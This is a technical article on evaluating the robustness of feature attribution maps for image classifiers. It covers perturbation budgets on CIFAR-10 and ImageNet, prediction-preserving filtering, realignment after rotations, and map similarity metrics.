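# How to evaluate the robustness of feature attribution methods, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and larger benchmarks

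## What attribution maps are and what a robustness claim says

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. In an image, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores, laid out as a picture, form an attribution map. After a classifier labels a tissue image malignant, a pathologist might use such a map to decide which region to examine.

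Attribution robustness is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes how, without it, the pathologist would see two scans that look identical and are both labelled malignant, but whose maps highlight different places. The paper also introduced early attribution attacks, which search for small image changes that alter the map but not the prediction.

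An image classifier computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Many attribution methods explain the logit of the predicted class instead of its probability, because a probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using logits when they generated images to maximise a class's score. Below, $x$ is an image written as a list of $d$ numbers, $F_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $g(x)$ is the attribution map.

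### How the main methods compute a map

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) sorts attribution methods into three families: those that send a signal backwards through the network to the input, those that weight the network's internal activations, and those that alter the input and record how the output changes.

**Input gradients.** The gradient of a logit measures how fast the logit changes as each pixel value changes. Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient's absolute value and keep the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. This requires only one backward pass through the network. The weakness of a gradient is that it only describes the effect of small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to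 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the output.

**Integrated Gradients.** Their remedy is to start from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and average the gradients along the straight line from there to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with the average gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points. The exact scores add up to $F_c(x) - F_c(x')$, a property called completeness, so comparing the sum of the approximate scores with this difference is a quick check on whether $m$ is large enough. In the one-input network, the correct score is 1. Five steps give 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they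 used 100 to 1,000 on a translation network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that 128 steps were enough for the AlexNet model, based on a comparison with 300-step maps on ImageNet photographs.

**Grad-CAM.** A convolutional network computes grids of activations, called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of the logit of class $c$ with respect to each feature map $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, and averages it over the map's positions to get a weight, $\alpha_k^c$. The attribution map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. For the VGG network, this map has only 14 by 14 values and is then enlarged to the size of the image. On a 224 by 224 image, each value covers about 16 by 16 pixels, so Grad-CAM cannot show fine detail.

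**Masking and resampling.** Occlusion, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a grey square over the image and records how far the probability of the correct class drops at each position. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of the patches, and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. The linear model's weights are the patches' scores.

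*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Exact computation requires evaluating $2^M$ subsets of $M$ features, which is infeasible for images. Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's but weights the samples differently.

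Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced RISE, which multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network gives the class when it sees the masked image. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control that needs no access to the network's internals. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE all draw random samples, so two runs on the same image give slightly different maps. A tester has to fix the random seed or measure that difference first, or it will be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

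These methods can disagree even on trivial functions. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". On real models, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement is separate from robustness, which compares a method with itself.

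### A formal definition

The usual worst-case definition measures how far the map can move at an image $x$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $D$ is a distance between two maps, and the norm and the size $\epsilon$ together form the perturbation budget. An image and its perturbed version form a prediction-preserving pair if they meet the last condition. The smaller the maximum, the more robust the method is at $x$. Ghorbani and colleagues posed the problem in this form. Anani and colleagues describe the failure as equal predictions with unequal maps. Taken literally, almost every method would fail that test because of tiny numerical differences, so the choice of $D$ has to reflect how much change counts.

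Researchers vary the conditions in the robustness definition. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest distance between the original map and the map of any input within a given radius, with no requirement that the prediction stay the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, add the requirement that the logit of the predicted class stay close, and they average over similar images instead of taking the maximum. They want a score for the attribution method that does not depend on how sharply the classifier's output changes. The worst-case definition measures the method and the model together, because $g$ is computed from the classifier.

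The norm matters more than the notation suggests. The L-infinity norm of a change is its largest single entry, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take a grey image of three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200:

- Raising every pixel by 4 gives the change (4, 4, 4), with an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of √48, about 6.9.
- Raising only the last pixel by 6 gives (0, 0, 6), and both norms are 6.

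An L-infinity budget of 5 allows the faint change to the whole image but not the change to one pixel, while an L2 budget of 6.5 allows only the one-pixel change. Neither norm is always stricter, so "a small perturbation" has no definite meaning without a norm. Papers often divide pixel values by 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps on the original 0 to 255 scale.

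### The six parts of a complete claim

A reader could not test the claim "Integrated Gradients is fragile on ImageNet" because it names only a method and a dataset. The experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues specifies everything the claim leaves out.

| Part | What to state | The claim filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | Name and settings | Integrated Gradients of the predicted class's logit, 100 steps, a mean-colour baseline, absolute scores rescaled to sum to one |
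| Model | Architecture and weights | A pre-trained SqueezeNet |
| Set of images | Source, number and selection | 512 random ImageNet test images that the model classifies correctly |
| Allowed perturbations | Norm, size and condition on the prediction | L-infinity of at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, same predicted class |
| Distance between maps | The exact metric | Share of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels that drop out of the top 1,000 |
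| Summary | Average or worst case | The most damaging result of a 300-step search on each image, aggregated over the 512 images |

The settings in the table's first row differ from those of Sundararajan and colleagues, who used a black baseline and an output between 0 and 1. "Integrated Gradients" therefore refers to a different computation in the table than in their paper. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such choices and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

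Summarizing the results involves two decisions, one within each image and one across images. Within an image, a tester can average over random perturbations or search for the worst one. The average measures robustness to random noise, such as camera noise, and the search measures robustness to an adversary. The same method on the same model can do well on one and badly on the other. Even a long search may miss the worst perturbation. Ruling that out requires a certificate, which guarantees that no perturbation within the budget changes the map by more than a stated amount. Across images, the tester must choose how to combine the scores, and a mean can look good even when a tenth of the maps change drastically.

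Authors use "stability" for quite different properties, so two papers can both report a stable method without having any measurement in common. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists definitions that compare the maps of similar inputs. It also lists one that marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant, then checks that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to the relevant set. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes stability under small perturbations an axiom and has separate axioms for redundant features and gradual drift.

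### Why robustness and faithfulness need separate tests

Suppose an attribution method returns the same picture, say a bright disc in the centre, for every image and every model. Then $g(x+\delta) = g(x)$ for every $\delta$, so the distance between the two maps is zero under any norm and any perturbation budget. The method is as robust as possible, even though the picture explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation is optimal for max-sensitivity and related measures.

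What the disc lacks is faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the model actually uses. Yeh and colleagues measure the lack of it as infidelity. They draw a sizeable change $I$ to the image, use the scores to predict the resulting change in the output, and average the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top g(x) - (F_c(x) - F_c(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A map of zeros always predicts no change, so its infidelity equals the mean squared change in the logit, which is large for any model that responds to its input. For a linear classifier, $F_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the gradient map is $w$ at every image and its infidelity is zero. Both maps are constant, so a robustness test gives them the same perfect score.

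A faithful map can also score poorly on a robustness test. If a network switches from relying on a dog's ears to relying on its tail within the perturbation budget, a faithful map has to change too, and the test penalizes that change. Still, robustness and faithfulness often improve together. When Yeh and colleagues smoothed explanations by averaging them over nearby inputs, both sensitivity and infidelity fell in most of their experiments. They recommend moderate smoothing, because unlimited smoothing produces the constant map.

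Faithfulness tests also have problems. Petsiuk and colleagues use deletion, which blanks out pixels from the highest-scored downwards and records how quickly the class probability falls. A smaller area under the probability curve is better, and on ImageNet with ResNet50 they report 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. But a half-blanked photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that the class probability may drop for that reason alone. It is sensible to report robustness and faithfulness side by side, as Anani and colleagues do for 12 methods on five ImageNet models.

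### The datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has three colour values, so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values.

The 2012 version of ImageNet, which most papers use, has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, and researchers usually crop them to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows a change with an L2 norm of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and up to 12.2 on ImageNet. An attribution map with one score per pixel has 1,024 scores on CIFAR-10 and 50,176 on ImageNet.

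Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet made by the research group fast.ai. It has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, and they are easy to tell apart. Its images have 150,528 input values after the usual cropping, the same as ImageNet's, so it is useful for full-resolution trial runs that take little compute.

MS COCO images show everyday scenes, often with several labelled objects, drawn from 80 categories. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on the 2014 version by picking a category present in the image and computing the map for that category. Before testing robustness on such scenes, evaluators must decide whether "the prediction stayed the same" refers to the chosen category alone or to every object the model predicts.

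## Choosing the perturbations and deciding which image pairs count

Before running a robustness test, a tester must decide which image perturbations to allow and which of the resulting image pairs to compare. The choice of perturbation alone can reverse a ranking of attribution methods.

### Worst-case, random and ordinary changes

Searching for the worst-case perturbation suits settings with an adversary, such as a company that wants its model to appear to rely on sensible evidence during an audit. Random noise imitates small accidental errors. Rotation, brightness changes and JPEG compression test whether the attribution map stays similar under ordinary changes caused by cameras and file formats.

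Random noise alone can change attributions substantially. In tests on a detector of AI-made images, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 reordered the pixels by importance almost arbitrarily. A stable ranking under random noise would be less informative, because a search can find a perturbation that changes the ranking even when thousands of random samples miss it.

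In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested the same methods under both worst-case and ordinary changes. The table gives their structural similarity scores for a ResNet50 on photographs of skin lesions. Structural similarity compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps, and equals 1 when the maps are identical. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

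| Perturbation | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Searched worst case, at most 2/255 per value | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| JPEG compression | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Speckle noise | 0.61 | 0.78 |

SmoothGrad performs best under attack but is outperformed under every ordinary change. Its score varies little between rows, which is odd given how different the perturbations are. This may be because SmoothGrad, like LIME and RISE, draws random samples, so its maps differ between runs even on the same image.

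Ordinary image changes usually far exceed the norm budgets of worst-case tests. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) multiply brightness by 1.5, which raises a mid-grey value from 0.5 to 0.75. This change of about 64/255 is eight times a typical budget of 8/255, so a certificate for that budget does not cover it. Their other settings are a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 and JPEG compression at quality 40. They chose each setting to resemble a condition found in use, such as a tilted handheld camera or poor light.

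They test only one size of each change and suggest that later work try a range, for example rotations from 5 to 30 degrees. A range is worth the extra computation because a model's behaviour can change abruptly as the perturbation grows. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value to a CIFAR-10 image, their model misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%.

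### One budget at different image sizes

If all $d$ values of an image change by $\epsilon$, the L2 norm of the change is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The table gives this norm for a change of 8/255. Its last column shows how much each value changes when a fixed L2 norm of 0.5 is spread evenly over the image.

| Image | Values | L2 norm of 8/255 in every value | Change per value for an L2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
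| MNIST digit, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.88 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet crop, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 ImageNet crop changes each value by a third of one brightness step, which would be lost to rounding if the picture were saved as an ordinary 8-bit file. An attack can still concentrate the budget on a few pixels, but the same L2 limit is much tighter on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. To allow the same change per value as on CIFAR-10, the L2 budget has to be multiplied by 7, the square root of the ratio of values per image (150,528/3,072). An L-infinity budget needs no conversion because it limits each value separately.

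Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an L2 norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so noise with $\sigma = 0.03$ has a norm of about 11.6 on an ImageNet crop, close to the 12.2 above. Its largest single entry, however, is typically about 0.14, more than four times 8/255. Comparing this noise with an 8/255 attack would therefore mix the benefit of searching with the difference in budget. Drawing the random samples from within the attack's budget removes that difference.

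Preprocessing can also change a perturbation budget unnoticed. Most ImageNet models subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If a program adds 8/255 after that step, the change is about 1.8/255 on the pixel scale. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore perturb images before normalising them. The relative size of a shift likewise depends on whether it is applied before or after an image is enlarged. A shift of 20 pixels is 63% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image at its original size, but 9% once the image is enlarged to 224 pixels.

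### The prediction-preserving rule

An attribution map explains one class. If a perturbation changes the prediction from cat to dog, the first map explains the cat logit and the second explains the dog logit. A good method should give different maps for the two classes, so counting the difference as fragility would penalize correct behavior. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore score only pairs in which the prediction stays the same, and they report the retention rate beside every result. They point out that several established benchmarks do not check whether the prediction has changed.

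The tests by Repetto and colleagues show why filtering matters. Their attack accepts a perturbed image only if the predicted class stays the same. But they applied the ordinary corruptions to all test images, and JPEG compression cut the ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions from 91% to 77%. At least 14% of the predictions must have changed, and without a filter those pairs count against the attribution methods in the JPEG row above.

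Filtering biases the sample because it removes images near a decision boundary first and leaves those that are easy for the model. Suppose two models produce equally stable maps, with a similarity of 0.8 on 60 easy images and 0.4 on 40 hard ones. Model A changes its prediction on all the hard images, so its filtered score is 0.8. Model B keeps every prediction, so its score is 0.64. B looks worse only because its predictions are more robust. Scoring both models on the images that both retain makes the comparison fair, but the result then describes only easy images, so the retention rate still has to be reported with it.

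Published accuracy figures allow a rough check on a retention rate. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a ResNet-50 correctly classifies 80.3% of ImageNet images before rotation and 67.7% after. At least 80.3 + 67.7 − 100 = 48% of the images must therefore be correct both times and keep their class. At least 12.6% must change class, because accuracy fell by that much, so retention is between 48% and about 87%. The same calculation for their shifted images gives at least 53%, whereas Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar retained at most 0.6% of pairs after a shift on any model or dataset. The two shifts differ in detail, but the gap is wide enough to justify checking the code.

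### Stricter rules

The predicted class can stay the same while the model becomes much less confident. With ten classes, the probability of "cat" could fall from 0.98 to 0.35 and still be the highest. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter filter that would also drop pairs whose confidence changes by more than a threshold. They did not use it, partly because it requires choosing that threshold. Its effect on robustness scores is unknown, but it would lower retention and make the sample more biased.

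Another option is to keep the pairs and adjust the score. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) measures the change in the map relative to the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations, so a large change in the map is penalised less when the model's behaviour also changes a lot.

Kiourti and colleagues put the limit on the logit of the predicted class, $y$. They call an image $\tilde{x}$ similar to $x$ if it belongs to the set

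$$S = \{\tilde{x} : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,\ \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho\}$$

Here $\delta$ limits the change in the logit, and $\rho$ limits the change in the image. Limiting the change in one logit does not limit the change in confidence, because confidence also depends on the other logits. For example, if a two-class model's logits move from (5, 0) to (5, 4.9), the predicted class's logit stays the same, but its probability drops from 99% to 52%. Limiting the change in the gap between the two highest logits would exclude this image pair.

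### Output Similarity-based Robustness

Their robustness score is the average distance between the map of the original image and the maps of similar images:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim D}\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|_2\big]$$

$D$ is the unknown distribution of images in $S$, and lower scores are better. Kiourti and colleagues argue that tests based on small perturbations use tools from adversarial robustness research, and so partly measure how well the model resists such perturbations.

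To sample from $D$, they train a separate generative adversarial network for each test image $x$. The generator turns 100 random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of $x$, so the generator learns to produce near-copies of it. Extra terms in the generator's loss push it to keep the predicted class and to control the logit.

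The procedure departs from the definition in two places. Training does not enforce the limit $\rho$, and the paper says that generated images can look alike without being close in L2 norm, so the test has no stated perturbation budget. The logit term, as printed, is also reversed. With $\delta = 5$, it penalises an image whose logit is 1 below the original's, which the definition allows, but not one whose logit is 6 below, which the definition excludes. This may matter little in practice, because the paper deliberately sets $\delta$ high enough to include nearly every image that keeps its class, which brings its rule close to the ordinary prediction-preserving one.

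The experiments used two models trained on each of three datasets. The badly trained versions had the same settings, but their training stopped after one or two passes through the training data.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 83.9% | 56.9% |
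| Chest X-rays | VGG16 | 94.5% | 76.5% |

They then ranked attribution methods on both models. A sensitivity score based on nearby training images ranked the methods differently for the two models. On CIFAR-10, it placed Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one. On X-rays, Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, fell from third to last. OSR gave the same order for both models on all three datasets. It also ranked SmoothGrad second for robustness, but SmoothGrad scored lowest on fidelity, a measure of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients did poorly on robustness and well on fidelity.

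### Should the score ignore the model's own robustness?

Current scores probably mix the method's robustness with the model's. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that the same attribution methods tend to get better sensitivity scores on robust models. Jiao and colleagues raised a score for the overlap of a vision transformer's attribution maps from 0.14 to 0.27 by fine-tuning the model to use the same evidence before and after an image is flipped or otherwise transformed.

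It is much less clear that anyone can separate them. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, come close for one family of methods. At each step from the baseline to the image, Integrated Gradients and its relatives divide the change in the model's output among the pixels. Suppose a step raises the output by 2 and two pixels share the credit equally, 1 each. After a perturbation, the map can change in two ways:

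- The output now rises by 3, and each pixel gets 1.5. Myana and colleagues call this the model response, and hold that a faithful method should show it.
- The output still rises by 2, but the split becomes 1.8 and 0.2. They call this weight variation, and their method has a setting, $\tau$, that limits it. Doubling $\tau$ halves the upper bound on this part, to a first approximation.

This partly supports Kiourti and colleagues, since some of the change in a map comes from the model. But even the part that the method controls is larger on a rougher model, because the split between pixels depends on the model's gradients, and the bound on weight variation grows with how sharply those gradients change.

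Matching the outputs does not remove this dependence. For example, a model with one input and the logit $F(x) = 5 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ has the gradient $10\cos(1000x)$, which is 10 at $x = 0$ and −10 at $x = 0.00314$. The logit is 5 at both points, so the pair passes any output-similarity rule even though the gradient map changes sign. OSR would count this change against the gradient method, although the shape of the model's function causes it.

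The experiments do not settle the question either. They varied how long the models trained, but having low accuracy is not the same as being easy to attack. Comparing an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one of similar accuracy would be a more direct test. The ranking could also stay constant because some methods produce smaller scores on every model. The OSR formula does not rescale the maps, so a method whose scores are ten times smaller gets a tenth of the OSR and therefore ranks better.

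Whether a robustness score should be independent of the model depends on the user. Someone choosing a default attribution method for many models would want a ranking that holds across them. A hospital with one deployed model needs to know whether its attribution maps will be stable. Its score should include the model's fragility, because it makes no difference to the pathologist whether the method or the model causes the instability.

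Training a generative network for one image took about 46 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about 3 minutes at 224 by 224 pixels. Kiourti and colleagues did not test on ImageNet, but at 3 minutes per image, the 512 ImageNet images that Ghorbani and colleagues used would take almost 26 hours on one machine, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take 104 days. The generated images can be reused for every attribution method, but the loss depends on the classifier's logits, so each new classifier needs a new set of networks. A sample of a few hundred ImageNet images is feasible, but a study of many architectures would need a generator that works for more than one image.

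### Realigning maps after a rotation or shift

An attribution map should stay the same when the image's brightness changes and move with the image when it is rotated or shifted. Tětková and Hansen (2023) set out these two expectations in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* and found that explanations were typically less robust than classifications, whether or not the model had trained on such changes.

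Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, give the expectations a precise form. An explanation is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes, and equivariant if it undergoes the same change as the input. For attribution maps they use the equivariance score:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} s\big(g(t(x)),\; t(g(x))\big)$$

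$T$ is a set of transformations, such as all shifts of the image, and $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. To realign the maps, the tester applies the transformation to the original map, which gives $t(g(x))$, and compares the result with the new map.

If a row of four pixels has the map (0, 9, 1, 0) and the image shifts one pixel to the right, a perfect method returns (0, 0, 9, 1). The cosine similarity between the two maps is 9/82, or about 0.11, so a tester who compares them without realigning them would call a perfect method fragile. Shifting the original map one pixel to the right before the comparison gives a similarity of 1.

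This casts doubt on one finding of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar. They conclude that geometric changes (rotations and shifts) destabilise maps more than brightness changes and noise do, because their combined robustness score averages 0.497 for the geometric changes and 0.557 for the others. They acknowledge that geometric changes break the pixel-by-pixel alignment of the maps but describe no step that restores it, so misalignment may explain some or all of the difference in scores.

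Even with realignment, a score below 1 does not always indicate a flaw in the method. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested models built to give exactly the same output after every transformation. Gradient SHAP still scored below 1, because it compares the image with random baselines that do not move with it. Integrated Gradients with a plain black baseline is provably equivariant for these models, because a shift or flip leaves the baseline unchanged. The researchers then tested models whose predictions were only almost unchanged, as in most real networks, and the maps became substantially less equivariant. Some of this change may faithfully reflect the network, which may use different evidence after a rotation.

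Flips and whole-pixel shifts are the best place to start, because they move pixels without blending them. A 15-degree rotation requires interpolation, which blurs the map. Rotating a map forward and back and comparing the result with the original map shows how much the blurring alone lowers similarity. The tester should also exclude the strips and corners that the transformation fills with black, since they have no counterpart in the original image. For Grad-CAM, shifts should move the map by whole cells. On a ResNet-50 the map has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so it can match a 32-pixel shift exactly but not a 20-pixel one.

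## Measuring how far two attribution maps differ

A robustness test reduces each pair of attribution maps to one number, and the choice of metric can decide the result. Take a row of eight pixels whose scores change like this:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| New map | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

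Pixels 3 to 6 have the highest scores in both maps, and only their order has changed. Common metrics give these two maps similarity scores ranging from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, $a$ is the original map, $b$ is the new map and $n$ is the number of pixels.

### Overlap of the top pixels

Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of the $k$ highest-scored pixels in $a$ and $b$. The top-k intersection is $|S \cap T|/k$. In the example, with $k = 2$, $S$ contains pixels 3 and 5 and $T$ contains pixels 4 and 6, so the score is 0. With $k = 4$, both sets contain pixels 3 to 6, and the score is 1.

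Ghorbani and colleagues used this metric because people often care only about the most important features. They set $k$ to 1,000 on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-10. The metric ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything outside it. It also ignores distance, so a top pixel counts as lost whether its importance shifts to a neighbouring pixel or to the opposite corner.

Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union, is $|S \cap T|/|S \cup T|$. An intersection of $p$ always gives a Jaccard overlap of $p/(2-p)$, so either can be computed from the other. For example, if the maps share half of their top pixels, the intersection is 0.5 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.33. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) applies Jaccard overlap to the top 20% of pixels to compare a model's maps before and after quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

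For LIME and other sampling methods, even the top $k$ features can change between runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* describes a way to find a $k$ small enough for the list to be reliable. The procedure runs the attribution method 50 times on one input, estimates the distribution of each feature's scores, and finds the longest list of top features whose distributions overlap little. The paper tests this on tabular data with few features. In its simulations, the reliable list became shorter as more features shared the same range of scores, so it would probably be very short for a map with 50,176 pixels. The procedure is more practical for LIME's patches.

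### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the example, four pixels move by two ranks each, so $\rho = 1 - 96/504 = 0.81$. Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of pixels and counts the $C$ pairs that keep their order and the $D$ pairs that reverse it:

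$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four of the 28 pairs reverse, which gives $\tau = 20/28 = 0.71$. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are both 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for unrelated ones. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's for single explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's for overall trends. Both formulas apply only when no two pixels have the same score. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which produces many ties, so its maps require tie-corrected versions.

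Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. If the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 map swap ranks with the next 1,000, the top-1,000 intersection falls to 0, but Spearman's correlation is still 0.9999. If the top 1,000 instead keep their ranks and the rest are shuffled at random, the intersection is 1 and the correlation is about 0.06. On a photograph with a small object and a large background, the correlation therefore mostly measures changes in the background.

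Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that gives the top of the ranking more weight. If $A_\ell$ is the share of the top $\ell$ features that two rankings have in common, then

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^n$$

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets $p = 1 - 1/n$ for data with 8 to 16 features. This rule gives 0.73 for the eight-pixel example. On an ImageNet map, it would spread the weight over nearly the whole ranking, whereas $p = 0.999$ would put 63% of the weight on the first 1,000 terms.

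### Comparing the scores and their positions

Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall scale of each map, and the largest scores dominate it. In the example, it is 316/324, or 0.98. Normalised L2 distance is the L2 norm of the difference between the maps after each is scaled to length 1. It equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(a,b)}$, which is 0.22 in the example, so reporting both metrics adds no information.

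How to interpret the cosine similarity between two maps depends on whether their scores can be negative. For independent maps with scores from a normal distribution centred on zero, the average cosine is 0. If the tester takes absolute values first, as many studies do, the average rises to about 0.64.

L2 distance can also hide changes in the top-ranked features. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and input with different random samples, and found that L2 distance often understated these changes. In an example based on a credit dataset, two runs for the same loan applicant shared none of their top three features.

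Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. Within a window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. With the eight pixels as one window and negligible constants, the score is 0.90. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses SSIM to measure stability under input changes. It suits images because it compares local patterns, but it gives no credit for a pattern that moves out of its window.

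The constants in SSIM can also make different maps look alike. They are usually set to $(0.01R)^2$ and $(0.03R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of possible attribution scores. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map to sum to one, so the average score on a 224 by 224 map is about 0.00002. If the software assumes $R = 1$, the constants are much larger than the other terms in the formula, and almost any two maps get an SSIM close to 1. Rescaling both maps to run from 0 to 1 avoids this.

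Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the map's centre of mass moves, which is the average pixel position weighted by the scores. In the example it moves by only 0.09 pixels. They found that this metric agreed best of their three with how much the maps seemed to change, though they ran no user study to test this. The metric ignores the map's shape, so the centre can stay where it was even if all the importance moves from the middle of the image to two opposite corners.

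### Sensitivity metrics

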